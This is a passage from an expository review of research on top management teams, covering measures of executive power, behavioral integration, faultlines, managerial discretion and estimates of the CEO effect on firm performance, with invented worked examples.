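so the first manager scores 1 and the last scores 0. They applied this to 2,553 firms from 2005 to 2013, leaving out the chairman and chief executive because these two always come first.

Ke and colleagues compared the scores with Finkelstein's four dimensions and three that they thought mattered in China: political connections, seniority and gender. Indicators of structural power alone explained 44.6 percent of the differences in rank within a team, while all seven dimensions together explained 49.5 percent. This may be because formal position accounts for most of an executive's power, or because the order of names is itself largely a record of formal position, since Chinese firms must list directors before other executives. When they looked at the two groups separately, the indicators explained only 27.1 percent of the differences among directors and 22.5 percent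 among other executives.

Finkelstein argued that researchers would predict strategy better by taking power into account. Ke and colleagues tested this on finance chiefs. Earlier research had found that finance chiefs with an accounting background avoid risky investments, so their firms should later have fewer failed projects to write off. Ke and colleagues found smaller write-offs at these firms, but only where the finance chief ranked first among the remaining executives. An accounting background made no reliable difference when the finance chief ranked lower, or in state-controlled companies, where finance chiefs may have little say over investment.

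This result supports Finkelstein's argument, although it concerns one executive's power over one kind of outcome. A fuller test would predict a range of strategies from the whole team's traits, with and without weighting each member by power. The result could also arise because a cautious firm both invests carefully and promotes its accountants.

### The chief executive's share of pay

Economists have mostly measured the power of the chief executive alone. In *The CEO Pay Slice*, Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2010) calculated the chief executive's share of the total pay of a firm's five top executives. This pay slice averaged 35 percent in their sample of 2,015 American firms between 1993 and 2004. An equal division would give each executive 20 percent.

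Firms with larger pay slices tended to have a lower Tobin's Q, which compares a firm's market value with the book value of its assets. In the basic analysis, a slice about 12 percentage points larger went with a Q about 0.06 lower the following year. These firms were also less profitable, and investors reacted worse when they announced acquisitions. Their chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after bad results and more likely to receive stock options at the month's lowest share price, which makes the options more valuable.

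A board might have good reasons to pay the chief executive so much more than the other executives. The chief executive may be unusually able, or the board may want to give the others a prize to compete for. A struggling firm may need a single strong leader, in which case low value could lead to a large pay slice. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that such reasons alone could explain the link with Tobin's Q. They think the well-timed options and poor acquisitions fit better with chief executives using their power to raise their pay. The link with Q was also concentrated in firms where shareholders had weak rights, which supports this view.

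But the pay slice is a noisy measure of power. Its rank correlation from one year to the next was only .44, and a chief executive's power seldom changes that much in a year. One large grant of options can raise the slice without giving the chief executive more power. Chatterjee and Hambrick treated a similar pay ratio as a sign of narcissism. A high pay slice could reflect power, narcissism or ability, and these would have different implications for what the firm does next.

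Pay may be an even weaker measure of power in China, where top executives' salaries often differ little. A few directors told Ke and colleagues that some owners pay everyone similar official salaries and reward the best performers with hidden bonuses.

### Powerful chief executives and variable results

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira looked for an effect of power that they could test without knowing what any executive wanted. Their idea, which draws on work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, is that executives make mistakes and that a group's compromise evens some of them out. The power-weight formula gives a simple version of the argument. If each executive's judgment contains an independent error with variance s², the variance of the error in the firm's choice is

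s²(w_1² + w_2² + … + w_n²).

With three equal executives, this is 0.33s². If one executive has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, it is 0.44s², and if one person decides alone, it is s². Firms with powerful chief executives should therefore have very good and very bad results more often. The effect would be weaker if the executives tended to make the same mistakes, for instance because they all relied on one forecast.

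Adams and colleagues studied 336 large American firms from 1992 to 1999. They used three signs of a powerful chief executive: being a founder of the firm, being the only manager on the board, and holding the main titles. Holding the main titles meant being both chairman and president, or being chairman of a firm with no president or chief operating officer.

When a founder was in charge, monthly stock returns were 18.5 percent further from the level that market movements would predict. They were 4.6 percent further from it when the chief executive was the only manager on the board. The chief executive's titles made no reliable difference. Founders' firms also had more variable profits. On average, firms with powerful chief executives did not perform worse than others. The links between power and variability were much stronger in industries where managers have more freedom to act.

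Variable results might instead lead to powerful chief executives, for example if boards concentrate power in a crisis. Adams and colleagues found little sign of this. Extreme stock returns did not predict that a chief executive would become the only manager on the board, but they were more likely after that happened.

To isolate differences in who ran the firm that should be unrelated to its current risks, the study used whether a firm's founders had died before 1992 and how many founders it had. Using these two facts raised the estimated effect of having a founder in charge on the standard deviation of monthly returns from 0.021 to 0.089. The average standard deviation was 0.094, so a founder would nearly double a firm's volatility. This effect seems too large to come from decision-making power alone. Firms whose founders have died may be more settled in ways that the controls for age and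 size miss.

The correlations among the three signs of power were also low, at most .19, and founders were slightly less likely than other chief executives to hold all the main titles. Similarly, Bebchuk and colleagues found that being chairman and being the only executive on the board together explained just 0.9 percent of the variation in the pay slice. The measures can still be useful despite these low correlations, because a founder with plenty of shares may not need titles. But a finding about founders may not apply to chief executives who are powerful for other reasons.

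Later research is more favorable to powerful chief executives than the pay-slice results. Gordon Phillips argues in *The Case for Powerful CEOs*, from the Tuck School of Business, that powerful chief executives are more likely to be among the best performers when a firm's product market changes quickly. Zheng found in 2023 that boards dismiss powerful chief executives less often in uncertain times, and that these executives perform better without receiving more pay. If boards keep them because they are effective, their power is partly a result of success, and researchers who find that power predicts good performance may have cause and effect backwards.

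### Asking insiders about influence

Researchers can also ask managers who has influence, as Pearce did to identify the dominant coalitions of small banks. In *Power Relationships Among Top Managers* (2006), managers at 51 hospitals identified the power relations in their own teams. The chief executive was almost always the most powerful member, but no team had a dominant chief executive and powerless colleagues. Studies that measure only the chief executive's power therefore leave out others who affect decisions.

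Insiders can also describe influence that never appears in an annual report. *Communication managers in the dominant coalition* reports that, in a survey of 161 large American companies, 37 percent of communications managers belonged to the dominant coalition. Members differed from non-members in expertise, mutual trust, social inclusion and participation in strategic decisions. Participation in strategic decisions is close to the definition of membership, so it explains little. Trust and inclusion are more informative, because a manager can have both without a board seat or a high salary.

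Managers' answers can also be inaccurate, because managers may exaggerate their own influence or assume that whoever has the grandest title is in charge. A single rating can hide how a person's power varies from issue to issue, and Pondy raised a similar objection to measures of departmental power. At the appliance maker, the finance chief may decide how much to borrow but have little say over design.

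Some newer measures use records that people leave as they work. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) uses the length of scientists' careers to estimate how power is distributed in research teams, and finds that flatter teams have more impact. Researchers could calculate the same measure for thousands of executive teams, but long careers also bring experience, so career length, like pay, is an ambiguous sign of power.

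The way people talk may be a better clue to informal power. *Echoes of power* (2011) measures how far speakers pick up each other's use of small words such as articles and prepositions. In debates among Wikipedia editors and arguments before the US Supreme Court, people tended to echo those with more power. The method may transfer between settings better than looking for revealing words. In emails from the energy company Enron, "termination" was a clue to status, but it might mean nothing elsewhere. The echoes can be faint, though, and on Twitter they were only weakly related to follower counts. To use the method on a top team, researchers would need its emails or recordings of its meetings, which few companies would willingly hand over.

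## Whether top executives act as a team

A power weight describes an executive's share in a joint decision, but top executives may make few decisions jointly. In 1994 Hambrick, who had helped make top management teams central to strategy research, questioned whether many of these groups deserved to be called teams. He later described some as groups of semiautonomous "barons" who each ran a domain and had little to do with one another.

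Hambrick called the missing quality behavioral integration, the degree to which a top group "engages in mutual and collective interaction". In an integrated group, executives share information, collaborate and make decisions together. Heavey, Simsek and colleagues (2024) write in *Behavioral Integration at 30* that the idea has helped researchers explain when executives' traits will predict a firm's choices.

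Integration differs from friendliness. Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, in *Fast and high-quality decision-making*, contrast it with social integration, which covers things like satisfaction with colleagues and time spent together outside work. Executives can share figures and agree on a plan even if they dislike each other, and old friends may still run their departments separately.

### Strategy without a joint decision

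Suppose the appliance maker's production chief chooses the machines and its sales chief decides what to promise retailers. The yearly profits below are invented.

| | Sales promises one model | Sales promises many models |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines for one model** | $6 million | $1 million |
| **Machines for many models** | $1 million | $8 million |

The production chief's bonus depends on unit cost, so the chief buys machines for one model whatever sales does. The sales chief's bonus depends on revenue, so that chief promises many models. The company's strategy results from these two separate decisions, and neither chief would have proposed it for the whole firm. An analyst would infer from the factory that the company's goal was low cost, but from the catalogue that it was growth.

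If the executives had to agree on a plan, they would probably rule out the mismatched option and argue over the other two. Their relative power would then decide which of those two consistent policies the company followed. When they act separately, each sets the goals of one domain, and nobody sets the company's overall direction.

Executives can also agree on a goal in words but pursue different ones, and so work against one another. Shepherd and colleagues cite a car-parts maker whose managers discovered that they meant different things by "profit". The sales team meant gross margin, which does not subtract overheads such as office costs. The production group meant operating margin, which does. The finance team was managing for free cash flow, roughly the cash left after investment.

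Hambrick thought some firms did not need an integrated top group. He warned that integration could slow decisions, blur responsibility and waste managers' time. He described executives who had to sit through long status reports twice a week from colleagues in unrelated businesses. If a company owns a brewery and a shipping line, the heads of the two businesses may have little to decide together.

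### Surveys of behavioral integration

In *Modeling the Multilevel Determinants of Top Management Team Behavioral Integration*, Simsek, Veiga and colleagues used survey data from 402 firms in 2005 to study what produces integration. Characteristics of the chief executive, the team and the firm each explained some of the differences in integration, and all three together explained the most. One relevant characteristic was the chief executive's collectivist orientation, roughly a preference for group aims over individual ones. Similarly, Ling, Simsek and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Transformational Leadership's Role in Promoting Corporate Entrepreneurship* that chief executives with a transformational style, who inspire people to work for shared aims, influence how integrated their teams are. Executives may therefore work closely together because a powerful chief executive wants them to,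 so integration is not evidence that they share power equally.

For a 2006 paper, Michael Lubatkin and colleagues surveyed chief executives and other top managers at 139 small and medium-sized firms. Firms with more integrated top teams were more ambidextrous, meaning better able to exploit their existing business efficiently while exploring new products and markets. Ambidextrous firms also reported better performance relative to others. Cyert and March claimed that firms cope with conflicting targets by attending to them one at a time, but an integrated team may be able to pursue two at once, because the people responsible for each can work out what the other needs.

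*Finding the Micro-Foundations of Organizational Ambidexterity* reports a later test on 78 small and medium-sized firms. Integration was mostly associated with a high combined level of the two activities, and this combined level fully accounted for the link between integration and performance. With so few firms, however, the study could easily have missed a modest link through something else, such as faster decisions.

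In *Top management team behavioral integration, decision quality, and organizational decline*, Carmeli and Schaubroeck surveyed 116 top management teams and followed up with a case study. Teams whose members reported more integration made better strategic decisions, and their organizations showed less decline.

These surveys rely heavily on executives' descriptions of their own teams. A manager who is pleased with how a decision turned out may remember the discussion as open and cooperative, even if two people settled the matter in private. Success may also make executives more cooperative. When the appliance maker has money for both a new plant and a wider product range, its production and sales chiefs have less reason to hide their figures from each other.

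Shepherd and colleagues dealt with some of these problems in a 2023 study. They asked two top managers at each of 117 British firms about a recent major decision, such as an acquisition or a product launch, and averaged each pair's answers, which agreed reasonably well. After controls, a team one standard deviation higher in integration scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on decision quality and 0.33 higher on speed. Integration explained an additional 4 percent of the differences in quality and 8 percent of those in speed.

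The result for speed conflicts with Hambrick's warning. Shepherd and colleagues suggest that executives now exchange messages almost continuously, whereas Hambrick wrote when fax machines were common. They also argue that equal access to information leaves less room for office politics, and that a shared vocabulary reduces the need for explanation. Their survey measured neither of these two mechanisms, and the direct support for them comes from six interviews. The firms had 178 employees on average, so their executives may have met informally every day. Joint decisions could be much slower for the heads of a multinational's divisions.

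Integration seemed most useful when managers were unsure what to do. More uncertain decisions turned out worse in poorly integrated teams, but uncertainty made little difference to the quality of decisions in highly integrated ones. Shepherd and colleagues expected a similar pattern for how fast teams decided but did not find one.

Their data provide little sign that a firm's success creates integration. Past performance, which they took from company accounts, had a correlation of only .03 with integration. But the same two managers rated both their team and the decision's outcome after the event, so the success of the decision could still have affected their memory of how the team made it.

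Surveying the same firms repeatedly gives better evidence about the order of events. Researchers collected data from 131 small and medium-sized Chinese firms in four waves and found that abusive behaviour by chief executives went with less integrated top teams and worse performance. The pattern was stronger where executives' tasks depended more on one another. Repeated surveys make it less likely that one day's mood explains every answer, but an unmeasured cause, such as a failing market, could still make a chief executive abusive, divide the team and reduce profits.

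### Roles that require cooperation

Executives can also fail to act as a team because their jobs give them little reason to. Hambrick, Humphrey and Gupta (2015), in *Structural Interdependence Within Top Management Teams*, studied how far a firm's arrangements make its executives depend on each other. Structural interdependence describes the roles, ranks and rewards executives work under, unlike behavioral integration, which describes what they do. Aktan and Weis (2026), in *Changing From the Top*, measured all three from company records.

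| Facet | Executives are more interdependent when | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | They run functions that serve the whole firm, such as supply or marketing, instead of separate divisions | Share of the team in functional roles |
| Vertical | They have similar rank | Number of grades of job title (fewer means more interdependent) |
| Reward | They gain or lose together | How closely their bonuses and share-based pay move together, and how much of their pay is share-based |

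Executives with the same title can have different kinds of role. Aktan and Weis found two executives with the title head of operations, one at Procter & Gamble and the other at Seagate Technology. They classed the first role as divisional because the executive was responsible for the company's global profit centres, and the second as functional because the executive ran production and the supply chain.

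Structural interdependence may help explain why studies of team heterogeneity disagree. It hardly matters that one division head trained as a lawyer and another as an engineer if they never have to settle anything together. When they must agree on one budget and one product plan, their differences can improve the plan or lead to a quarrel. In a sample of technology firms, Hambrick and colleagues found that all three facets of interdependence strongly affected how heterogeneity was related to executives' departures and to firm performance. A study that pools teams with high and low interdependence could therefore find a weak average effect that doesn't describe either kind of team.

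The value of working closely together also depends on the team's structure. Barrick, Bradley and colleagues (2007) studied 94 top teams in *The moderating role of top management team interdependence* and found that the link between how a team worked together and how well it performed varied with how interdependent its members were. This supports Hambrick's view that some top groups can do without frequent meetings.

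Interdependence may also limit a chief executive's ability to impose personal preferences. In *Explorer CEOs*, Yan studied 318 large American firms from 2005 to 2015. Firms whose chief executives had more varied careers put more emphasis on exploring new business relative to exploiting what they had. These chief executives seemed less effective at promoting exploration when their teams were both highly mixed and structurally interdependent. One explanation is that colleagues who must cooperate on a plan have more chances to change it, though Yan did not observe their discussions.

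Chief executives can also change the structure. When Carly Fiorina took over the computer company HP in 1999, she found its businesses operating in silos and tied executives' bonuses to the results of the whole company. Aktan and Weis looked for similar changes after 182 successions at large American firms between 2007 and 2018. In the two years after a succession, the share of functional executives was about 5 percentage points higher at firms led by outsiders than at firms led by insiders, and executives' rewards were more closely aligned. Firms led by outsiders also had about 0.2 fewer grades of title, though this result was less certain. The change in roles was larger when the outsider had more power, as measured by titles and share of pay.

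However, outsiders had no reliable effect when Aktan and Weis combined the three facets into one index. The facets were also only weakly correlated. A firm may tie everyone's bonus to the same profit figure and still let each executive run a separate division, so it makes little sense to call its top group simply interdependent or independent.

### Teams that split in two

Executives may cooperate closely within two camps while the camps hardly cooperate with each other. In 1998, Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the idea of a faultline, a line that could divide a group into subgroups based on its members' traits. A faultline is strongest when several traits divide the group into the same subgroups.

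| Executive | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 60, engineer, long-serving | Aged 60, engineer, long-serving |
| 2 | Aged 60, engineer, long-serving | Aged 60, marketer, newly hired |
| 3 | Aged 40, marketer, newly hired | Aged 40, engineer, newly hired |
| 4 | Aged 40, marketer, newly hired | Aged 40, marketer, long-serving |

Both teams have two people of each age, two of each profession and two of each length of service, so they would get the same heterogeneity score on any measure that takes one trait at a time. But Team A divides into two pairs that share none of these traits with each other. In Team B, any two executives share exactly one trait, so an argument between engineers and marketers would put some people of the same age on opposite sides, and some people with similar lengths of service.

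The most common measure of faultline strength tries every way of splitting a team in two and finds the split that accounts for the most variation:

F = variation between the two subgroups ÷ total variation in the team.

If each trait counts equally, F is 1 for Team A and 1/3 for Team B. The measure is less suitable for larger groups, because it cannot detect three or more camps.

When a team has a strong faultline, whose goals prevail depends partly on how power is divided. If the two engineers in Team A have most of the power, the firm may follow a consistent policy that the marketers dislike. If the pairs are equally powerful, they may compromise or block each other's plans. Consistent with this reasoning, Alessandro Minichilli and colleagues found in 2010 that family firms performed better when family members made up either a small or a large share of the top team than when the share was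 in between.

*Upper Echelons Heterogeneity* reviews 35 studies of faultlines published between 2005 and 2024, 18 on top teams and 17 on boards. Studies that tested for a direct link between faultlines and financial performance mostly found a negative one. Some studies found benefits, particularly for other outcomes, and these can depend on the traits involved. In a 2019 study of Chinese firms, for example, faultlines based on traits such as age and gender were associated with less strategic change, while those based on knowledge and experience were associated with more. People from different fields may bring useful information even if they form separate groups.

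The review distinguishes dormant faultlines, which researchers can calculate from members' traits, from activated ones, which members perceive. A 2024 meta-analysis of 168 studies found that dormant faultlines harm teams when they become activated, because members then have more conflict and make less use of each other's information. Dormant faultlines were linked to worse performance among ordinary teams in laboratories, but not among top management teams. One possible reason is that a clear hierarchy can settle disputes that would divide a group of equals.

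Managers in joint ventures often come from two parent companies, so their teams can have factions from the start. Li and Hambrick (2005) found that larger differences between such factions went with more conflict and less behavioral integration, and through these with worse performance. The factions may also have different goals, since each parent company can want something different from the venture. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to differences in age or background could therefore come from a conflict of interest.

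Most studies cannot show whether executives notice the divisions that researchers calculate. Of the 35 studies, 27 used only archival data such as annual reports, and none included qualitative fieldwork. Dennis Veltrop and colleagues addressed this problem in 2015 by combining records of Dutch pension fund boards with a survey of their members. Faultlines between representatives of different interest groups were associated with worse performance because members saw the board as divided. The effect was weaker on boards that regularly discussed how they worked together.

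Divisions on a board can also affect the chief executive's power. Poor performance usually makes dismissal more likely, but Shin and You found in 2023 that this link was weaker on boards with strong demographic faultlines and stronger on boards with faultlines based on knowledge and experience. A chief executive may therefore keep setting a firm's direction after bad results because the directors are too divided to act. But a 2024 study found less financial fraud at firms with a sharper divide between inside and outside directors, perhaps because outsiders without close ties to the managers watch them more carefully.

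## When executives have room to shape the firm

An executive can dominate a firm and still have little to decide. Suppose the founder of an electricity company owns 80 percent of its shares, and none of the other managers dares to disagree. The founder's power weight is close to 1, but a regulator sets the company's prices, and the company has spent most of its money on cables and power stations that have no other use. The founder therefore has little managerial discretion, which is the range of actions open to an executive in a given firm, industry and country.

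### Inertia and choice

Hambrick and Finkelstein introduced the idea in 1987 to settle a dispute about whether managers matter. Population ecologists such as Michael Hannan and John Freeman had argued ten years earlier that organizations are largely inert. A steelworks, for example, cannot easily put its furnaces or furnace workers to a different use. Legal and financial barriers make it hard to enter or leave a market, managers lack information, and outsiders may distrust a firm that abandons the business it is known for. If so, industries change mainly because badly suited firms die and others replace them, and it matters little who runs any one firm. Theorists of strategic choice such as Child, by contrast, thought that managers could pick their markets and reshape their organizations.

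Astley and Van de Ven had already contrasted these positions in 1983 and looked for a partial reconciliation. Hambrick and Finkelstein treated the answer as a matter of degree. Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), in *Managerial Discretion*, a review of 45 studies, explain that each force in the model lies on a continuum and can widen or narrow a manager's options. On this view, the ecologists would be roughly right about the electricity company, and Child would be roughly right about a young software firm.

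### Where discretion comes from

An option adds to an executive's discretion only if the executive thinks of it and powerful stakeholders either accept it or cannot block it. The appliance maker's chief executive might consider building a plant, widening the range or selling the company. If the owners would veto a sale, two options remain. The owners might also accept a move to cheaper premises abroad, but this adds nothing to the chief executive's discretion if the idea never occurs to them.

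Hambrick and Finkelstein traced discretion to the industry, the organization and the executive.

| Source | More discretion | Less discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Products that differ between rivals, growing markets, unstable demand | A few dominant firms, heavy regulation, powerful suppliers or customers |
| Organization | Spare cash, unused borrowing capacity, available talent | Large size, old age, an ingrained culture, costly plant, powerful insiders who benefit from the present strategy |
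| Executive | Tolerance of ambiguity, ability to handle complexity, a strong power base | Commitment to the status quo, a belief that luck decides events |

Some of the powerful insiders in the table gained influence in the way Thompson described. The battery maker's purchasing chief, for example, would limit the discretion of any president who wanted to stop using lead.

### The same chief executive in two companies

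Upper echelons theory predicts that executives' traits affect strategy. Hambrick and Finkelstein's model adds that the effect should grow with discretion. In its simplest form,

S = a + bDT,

where S is a strategic choice, T is an executive trait, D is discretion on a scale from 0 to 1, and a is what an executive with an average trait would choose. The effect of one extra unit of the trait is bD, so it disappears when discretion is zero.

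Suppose S is the percentage of investment that goes to new ventures and T is a chief executive's taste for them, from −1 (very cautious) to +1 (very adventurous). Let b be 20. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Regulated utility (a = 5, D = 0.1) | Software firm (a = 30, D = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious chief executive | 3% | 12% |
| Average chief executive | 5% | 30% |
| Adventurous chief executive | 7% | 48% |

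The adventurous executive would have the same tastes after moving from the utility to the software firm, though an observer might think the new job had changed them. The goals revealed by a firm's choices are therefore a better guide to what its executives want when they have discretion. The utility's choices mostly reflect its regulator and its past investments.

The formula also predicts how much strategy will differ among firms. If executives' tastes vary equally in both industries, the variance in strategy due to those tastes is proportional to D², which makes it 81 times as large among the software firms. But an executive with many options may still leave things as they are. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, quote Hambrick and Finkelstein's caution that discretion "allows change and variations but does not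 ensure it".

The formula treats discretion and the trait as separate, but the model counts some of the executive's own traits as sources of discretion. An adventurous person may think of more options, which would raise both T and D. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring discretion by industry, but they then leave out the discretion that comes from the organization and the executive.

### Comparing industries

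In *Top Management Team Tenure and Organizational Outcomes*, Finkelstein and Hambrick (1989; published in a journal in 1990) tested whether the link between executives' length of service and a firm's strategy depends on how much discretion executives have. They compared three industries with high, medium and low discretion. Firms with long-serving top teams changed their strategies less and kept them closer to the industry average. Both links were strongest in computers, the high-discretion industry.

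Their results for performance fit the formula less well. Firms with long-serving teams performed closer to the industry average in computers but further from it in the medium-discretion industry, whereas lower discretion should only weaken the link. With only three industries, it is also hard to separate the effect of discretion from that of other differences, such as how quickly technology changes.

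To compare more industries, researchers needed a way to measure discretion. Hambrick and Abrahamson (1995), in *Assessing Managerial Discretion Across Industries*, asked a panel of academics to rate how much latitude managers had in each of 17 industries. Their ratings were highly consistent, and a panel of security analysts largely agreed with them. Industries with higher ratings grew faster, spent more on research and advertising, and had less capital tied up in plant and equipment. However, neither regulation nor unstable demand was related to the ratings, although both are in the 1987 model. Regulation may constrain managers less than Hambrick and Finkelstein thought, or 17 industries may be too few to detect its effect.

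Studies of American airlines before and after deregulation provide better evidence on regulation because they follow one industry over time. Goll, Johnson and Rasheed found in 2008 that the age, tenure, education and functional diversity of top management teams were linked to airlines' strategies after deregulation but not before. Peteraf and Reed found in 2007 that regulation led executives to spend wastefully on quality, such as on costly meals, and that they chose more efficient strategies once it ended. Both results suggest that executives gained room to act. But deregulation also brought new competitors, and airlines may have hired different executives to deal with them.

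Abrahamson and Hambrick (1997), in *Attentional Homogeneity in Industries*, studied what executives pay attention to, which is an earlier step. They used a computer to compare the wording of letters to shareholders from companies in 14 industries. Companies' letters were less alike in industries that allowed more discretion. This fits the prediction that firms with more discretion will differ more. Some of the difference may come from the businesses themselves, since two cement makers have fewer products to write about than two software firms.

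Conditions inside a firm, such as its size, can matter too. Miller, Kets de Vries and Toulouse interviewed top managers at 33 firms for a 1982 study. Among small firms, those whose executives believed they controlled events innovated more, took more risks, acted ahead of rivals more often and planned further ahead. Among large firms, only the tendency to act ahead of rivals was linked to this belief. This is what we would expect if size limits executives' discretion, but the groups were very small.

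Quigley and Hambrick reported in 2012 that when a former chief executive stayed on as board chairman, the successor sold fewer businesses, moved less money between activities and replaced fewer senior colleagues. These changes increased once the predecessor left. The successor was the same person before and after, so a difference in personality cannot explain the increase. It could still partly reflect the successor's growing experience, or a predecessor who left because change was already coming.

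### Differences between countries

Several studies of countries and ownership use the CEO effect, the share of differences in firm performance statistically attributed to who is chief executive. Executives with more discretion should produce more distinctive results, good or bad, which should make the CEO effect larger. Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, found that the effect was consistently larger in the United States than in Germany or Japan.

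*Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011) extended the comparison to 15 countries, using ratings of discretion from a panel of experts. Discretion was higher in countries with more individualism, more tolerance of uncertainty and looser social norms. It was also higher where share ownership was dispersed, the legal system came from English common law, and employers had more freedom to hire and dismiss. The results for five of the countries, with performance measured by return on assets, were as follows.

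| Country | Discretion rating | CEO effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.6 | 15.5% |
| Canada | 5.9 | 6.6% |
| Sweden | 5.1 | 9.9% |
| France | 4.0 | 20.3% |
| Japan | 3.0 | 6.3% |

The United States and Japan fit the theory, while Canada and France do not. Across all 15 countries, the correlation between the ratings and these CEO effects is about .44, so most of the variation in CEO effects has some other source. Part of it is probably chance, since the Swedish figure comes from only 25 firms. The experts may also have rated American executives' discretion highly because American executives are more famous.

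Boards seem to hold chief executives more responsible where discretion is higher. In a 2013 study of six countries, Crossland and Chen found that poor performance was most likely to lead to dismissal in the United States, followed by Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Haj Youssef (2017), in *The effects of inter-and intra-cultural variations on managerial discretion*, linked national discretion to a country's economic competitiveness. That link is harder to interpret because firms in a prosperous economy may simply have more money to experiment.

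### Private and public companies

Private ownership could narrow or widen a chief executive's options. A private company has less access to capital, and a few owners with much of their wealth in the firm can quickly stop a plan they dislike. But its chief executive faces less regulation and no quarterly pressure from the stock market. Quigley and colleagues tested which influence was stronger using Swedish government records from 1997 to 2013. They compared 1,501 private firms with 178 public ones, all with at least 250 employees.

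The CEO effect, the share of variation in return on assets attributed to chief executives, was 23.8 percent in private firms and 16.6 percent in public ones. Among 174 private firms and 174 public ones matched by industry, size and profitability, it was 27.6 and 16.4 percent. Lasting differences between firms, whoever was in charge, accounted for much more of the variation among public companies than among private ones. The results don't mean that private firms have better chief executives, because unusually bad performance raises the CEO effect as much as unusually good performance.

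The study did not measure discretion directly. Suppose a family that owns a company decides to expand abroad and appoints a new chief executive to carry out the plan. The calculation would credit the resulting change in profits to the chief executive, although the family set the goal. This problem is greater in private firms if their owners are more closely involved. Other studies find that pay rises with discretion, and public companies generally pay their chief executives more, which is puzzling if their chief executives have less effect on results.

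### Proxies and untested claims

Researchers have tested the industry part of the 1987 model much more than the rest. Of the 45 studies that Wangrow and colleagues reviewed, only four examined what produces discretion. In most of the others, researchers assumed that features such as market growth or research spending indicate discretion, and looked for its consequences. At the time of the review, the 1995 industry ratings were almost twenty years old, and nobody had replicated them. Researchers also had not tested whether tolerance of ambiguity, complex thinking, political skill or a strong power base gives executives more discretion.

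Industry proxies for discretion can mislead because they may have effects of their own. Fast growth, for instance, gives managers more options, but it also makes firms' results differ for reasons unrelated to management. Boyd and Gove asked in *Managerial Constraint* (2006) whether discretion was distinct from the older idea of an organization's task environment, which researchers measure in much the same way. The two differ in principle, since two executives in one industry can have very different boards and budgets, but a study that gives every firm in an industry the same discretion score cannot detect those differences.

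In 1999, Buchholtz, Amason and Rutherford measured discretion directly by asking chief executives how much they had over charitable giving. Firms with more resources gave more, apparently because their managers had more discretion. Once the researchers took the top team's values into account, discretion no longer had a significant effect of its own. Managers' values may have determined whether a firm with spare money gave any of it away. This finding bears closely on whose goals a firm pursues, though charity is a small part of most firms' strategy.

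### Discretion in a crisis

Most of these studies also treat discretion as fixed, although a recession can remove many of an executive's options within months. Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?*, studied the global financial crisis with data on 2,414 American and 3,352 Chinese firms from 2003 to 2017. For China they studied board chairmen, who usually represent the controlling shareholders and make the main decisions. In both countries, the CEO effect on profitability fell during the crisis and then recovered. It fell more in firms that entered the crisis with fewer financial resources, as we would expect if spare cash gives executives discretion.

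The fall in the United States has another possible explanation. The standard deviation of American firms' return on assets rose from about 10 to 13 percentage points in the crisis. If chief executives' contribution to the variance had stayed the same, its share of the total would have dropped by about two-fifths. This explanation does not work for China, where firms' returns became more alike.

The CEO effect on market value, by contrast, rose during the crisis. Kleindienst and colleagues suggest that investors paid more attention to who was in charge when past accounts became a poor guide to the future. This may help explain an apparent contradiction in earlier research. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) found larger CEO effects on return on assets in industries with more discretion, but Wasserman, Anand and Nohria (2010) found that chief executives mattered more where opportunities were scarce.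 The 2010 study used Tobin's Q, which depends on share prices. A large CEO effect on a market measure may partly reflect how much investors think a chief executive matters, which would make it a poor measure of discretion.

Discretion also creates a problem for owners, because executives can use it for private ends. Ponomareva and colleagues (2019) argue that boards can limit such behaviour by controlling strategy, but that this may also stop managers from using their expertise to pursue good opportunities. Directors who approve every major decision themselves could miss many opportunities at a software firm, but probably few at a regulated utility.

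## How much of firm performance is due to the CEO

The comparisons between countries, between private and public companies, and between normal times and crises all relied on the CEO effect, the share of differences in company performance attributed to the CEO. Estimates for large American companies range from about 4 percent to nearly 40 percent, and some researchers think most of the effect is luck. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate the effect.

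### Dividing up the differences

Researchers estimate the CEO effect by variance decomposition, which divides the variation in a measure such as return on assets among its possible sources. Suppose two appliance makers each have two CEOs over four years, with the invented returns shown below.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 13% (Ali) | 11% (Ali) | 7% (Berg) | 9% (Berg) | 10% |
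| Firm B | 1% (Cruz) | 3% (Cruz) | 7% (Diaz) | 5% (Diaz) | 4% |

The eight returns average 7 percent, and their squared distances from 7 add up to 112. The average is 7 percent in every year and both firms are in the same industry, so neither year nor industry explains any of the variation. If we predict each return from its firm's average, we account for 72 of the 112, or 64 percent. If we then use each chief executive's average (12, 8, 2 and 6), we account for another 32, or 29 percent. The remaining 8, or 7 percent, is unexplained variation within executives' terms.

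With thousands of firms, researchers do the same thing by regression:

return = overall average + year + industry + firm + CEO + unexplained remainder.

Researchers regress firm performance on four sets of indicator variables, for years, industries, firms and executives. Each indicator equals 1 for observations that belong to a particular year, industry, firm or executive, and 0 for all others. Researchers add the sets one at a time and credit each with the resulting increase in R², the share of variation in performance that the regression explains.

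The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of research in 1972 with a study of 167 American firms from 1946 to 1965. In *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, Hambrick and Quigley (2014) list the study's estimate of the leader's effect as 14.5 percent of the variation in return on sales. Lieberson and O'Connor counted any new president or chairman as a change of leader, so they must sometimes have recorded a change when the same person was still in charge. Many scholars cited their study as evidence that leaders matter little, but Alan Thomas argued in 1988 that it and the studies modelled on it had consistently shown the opposite.

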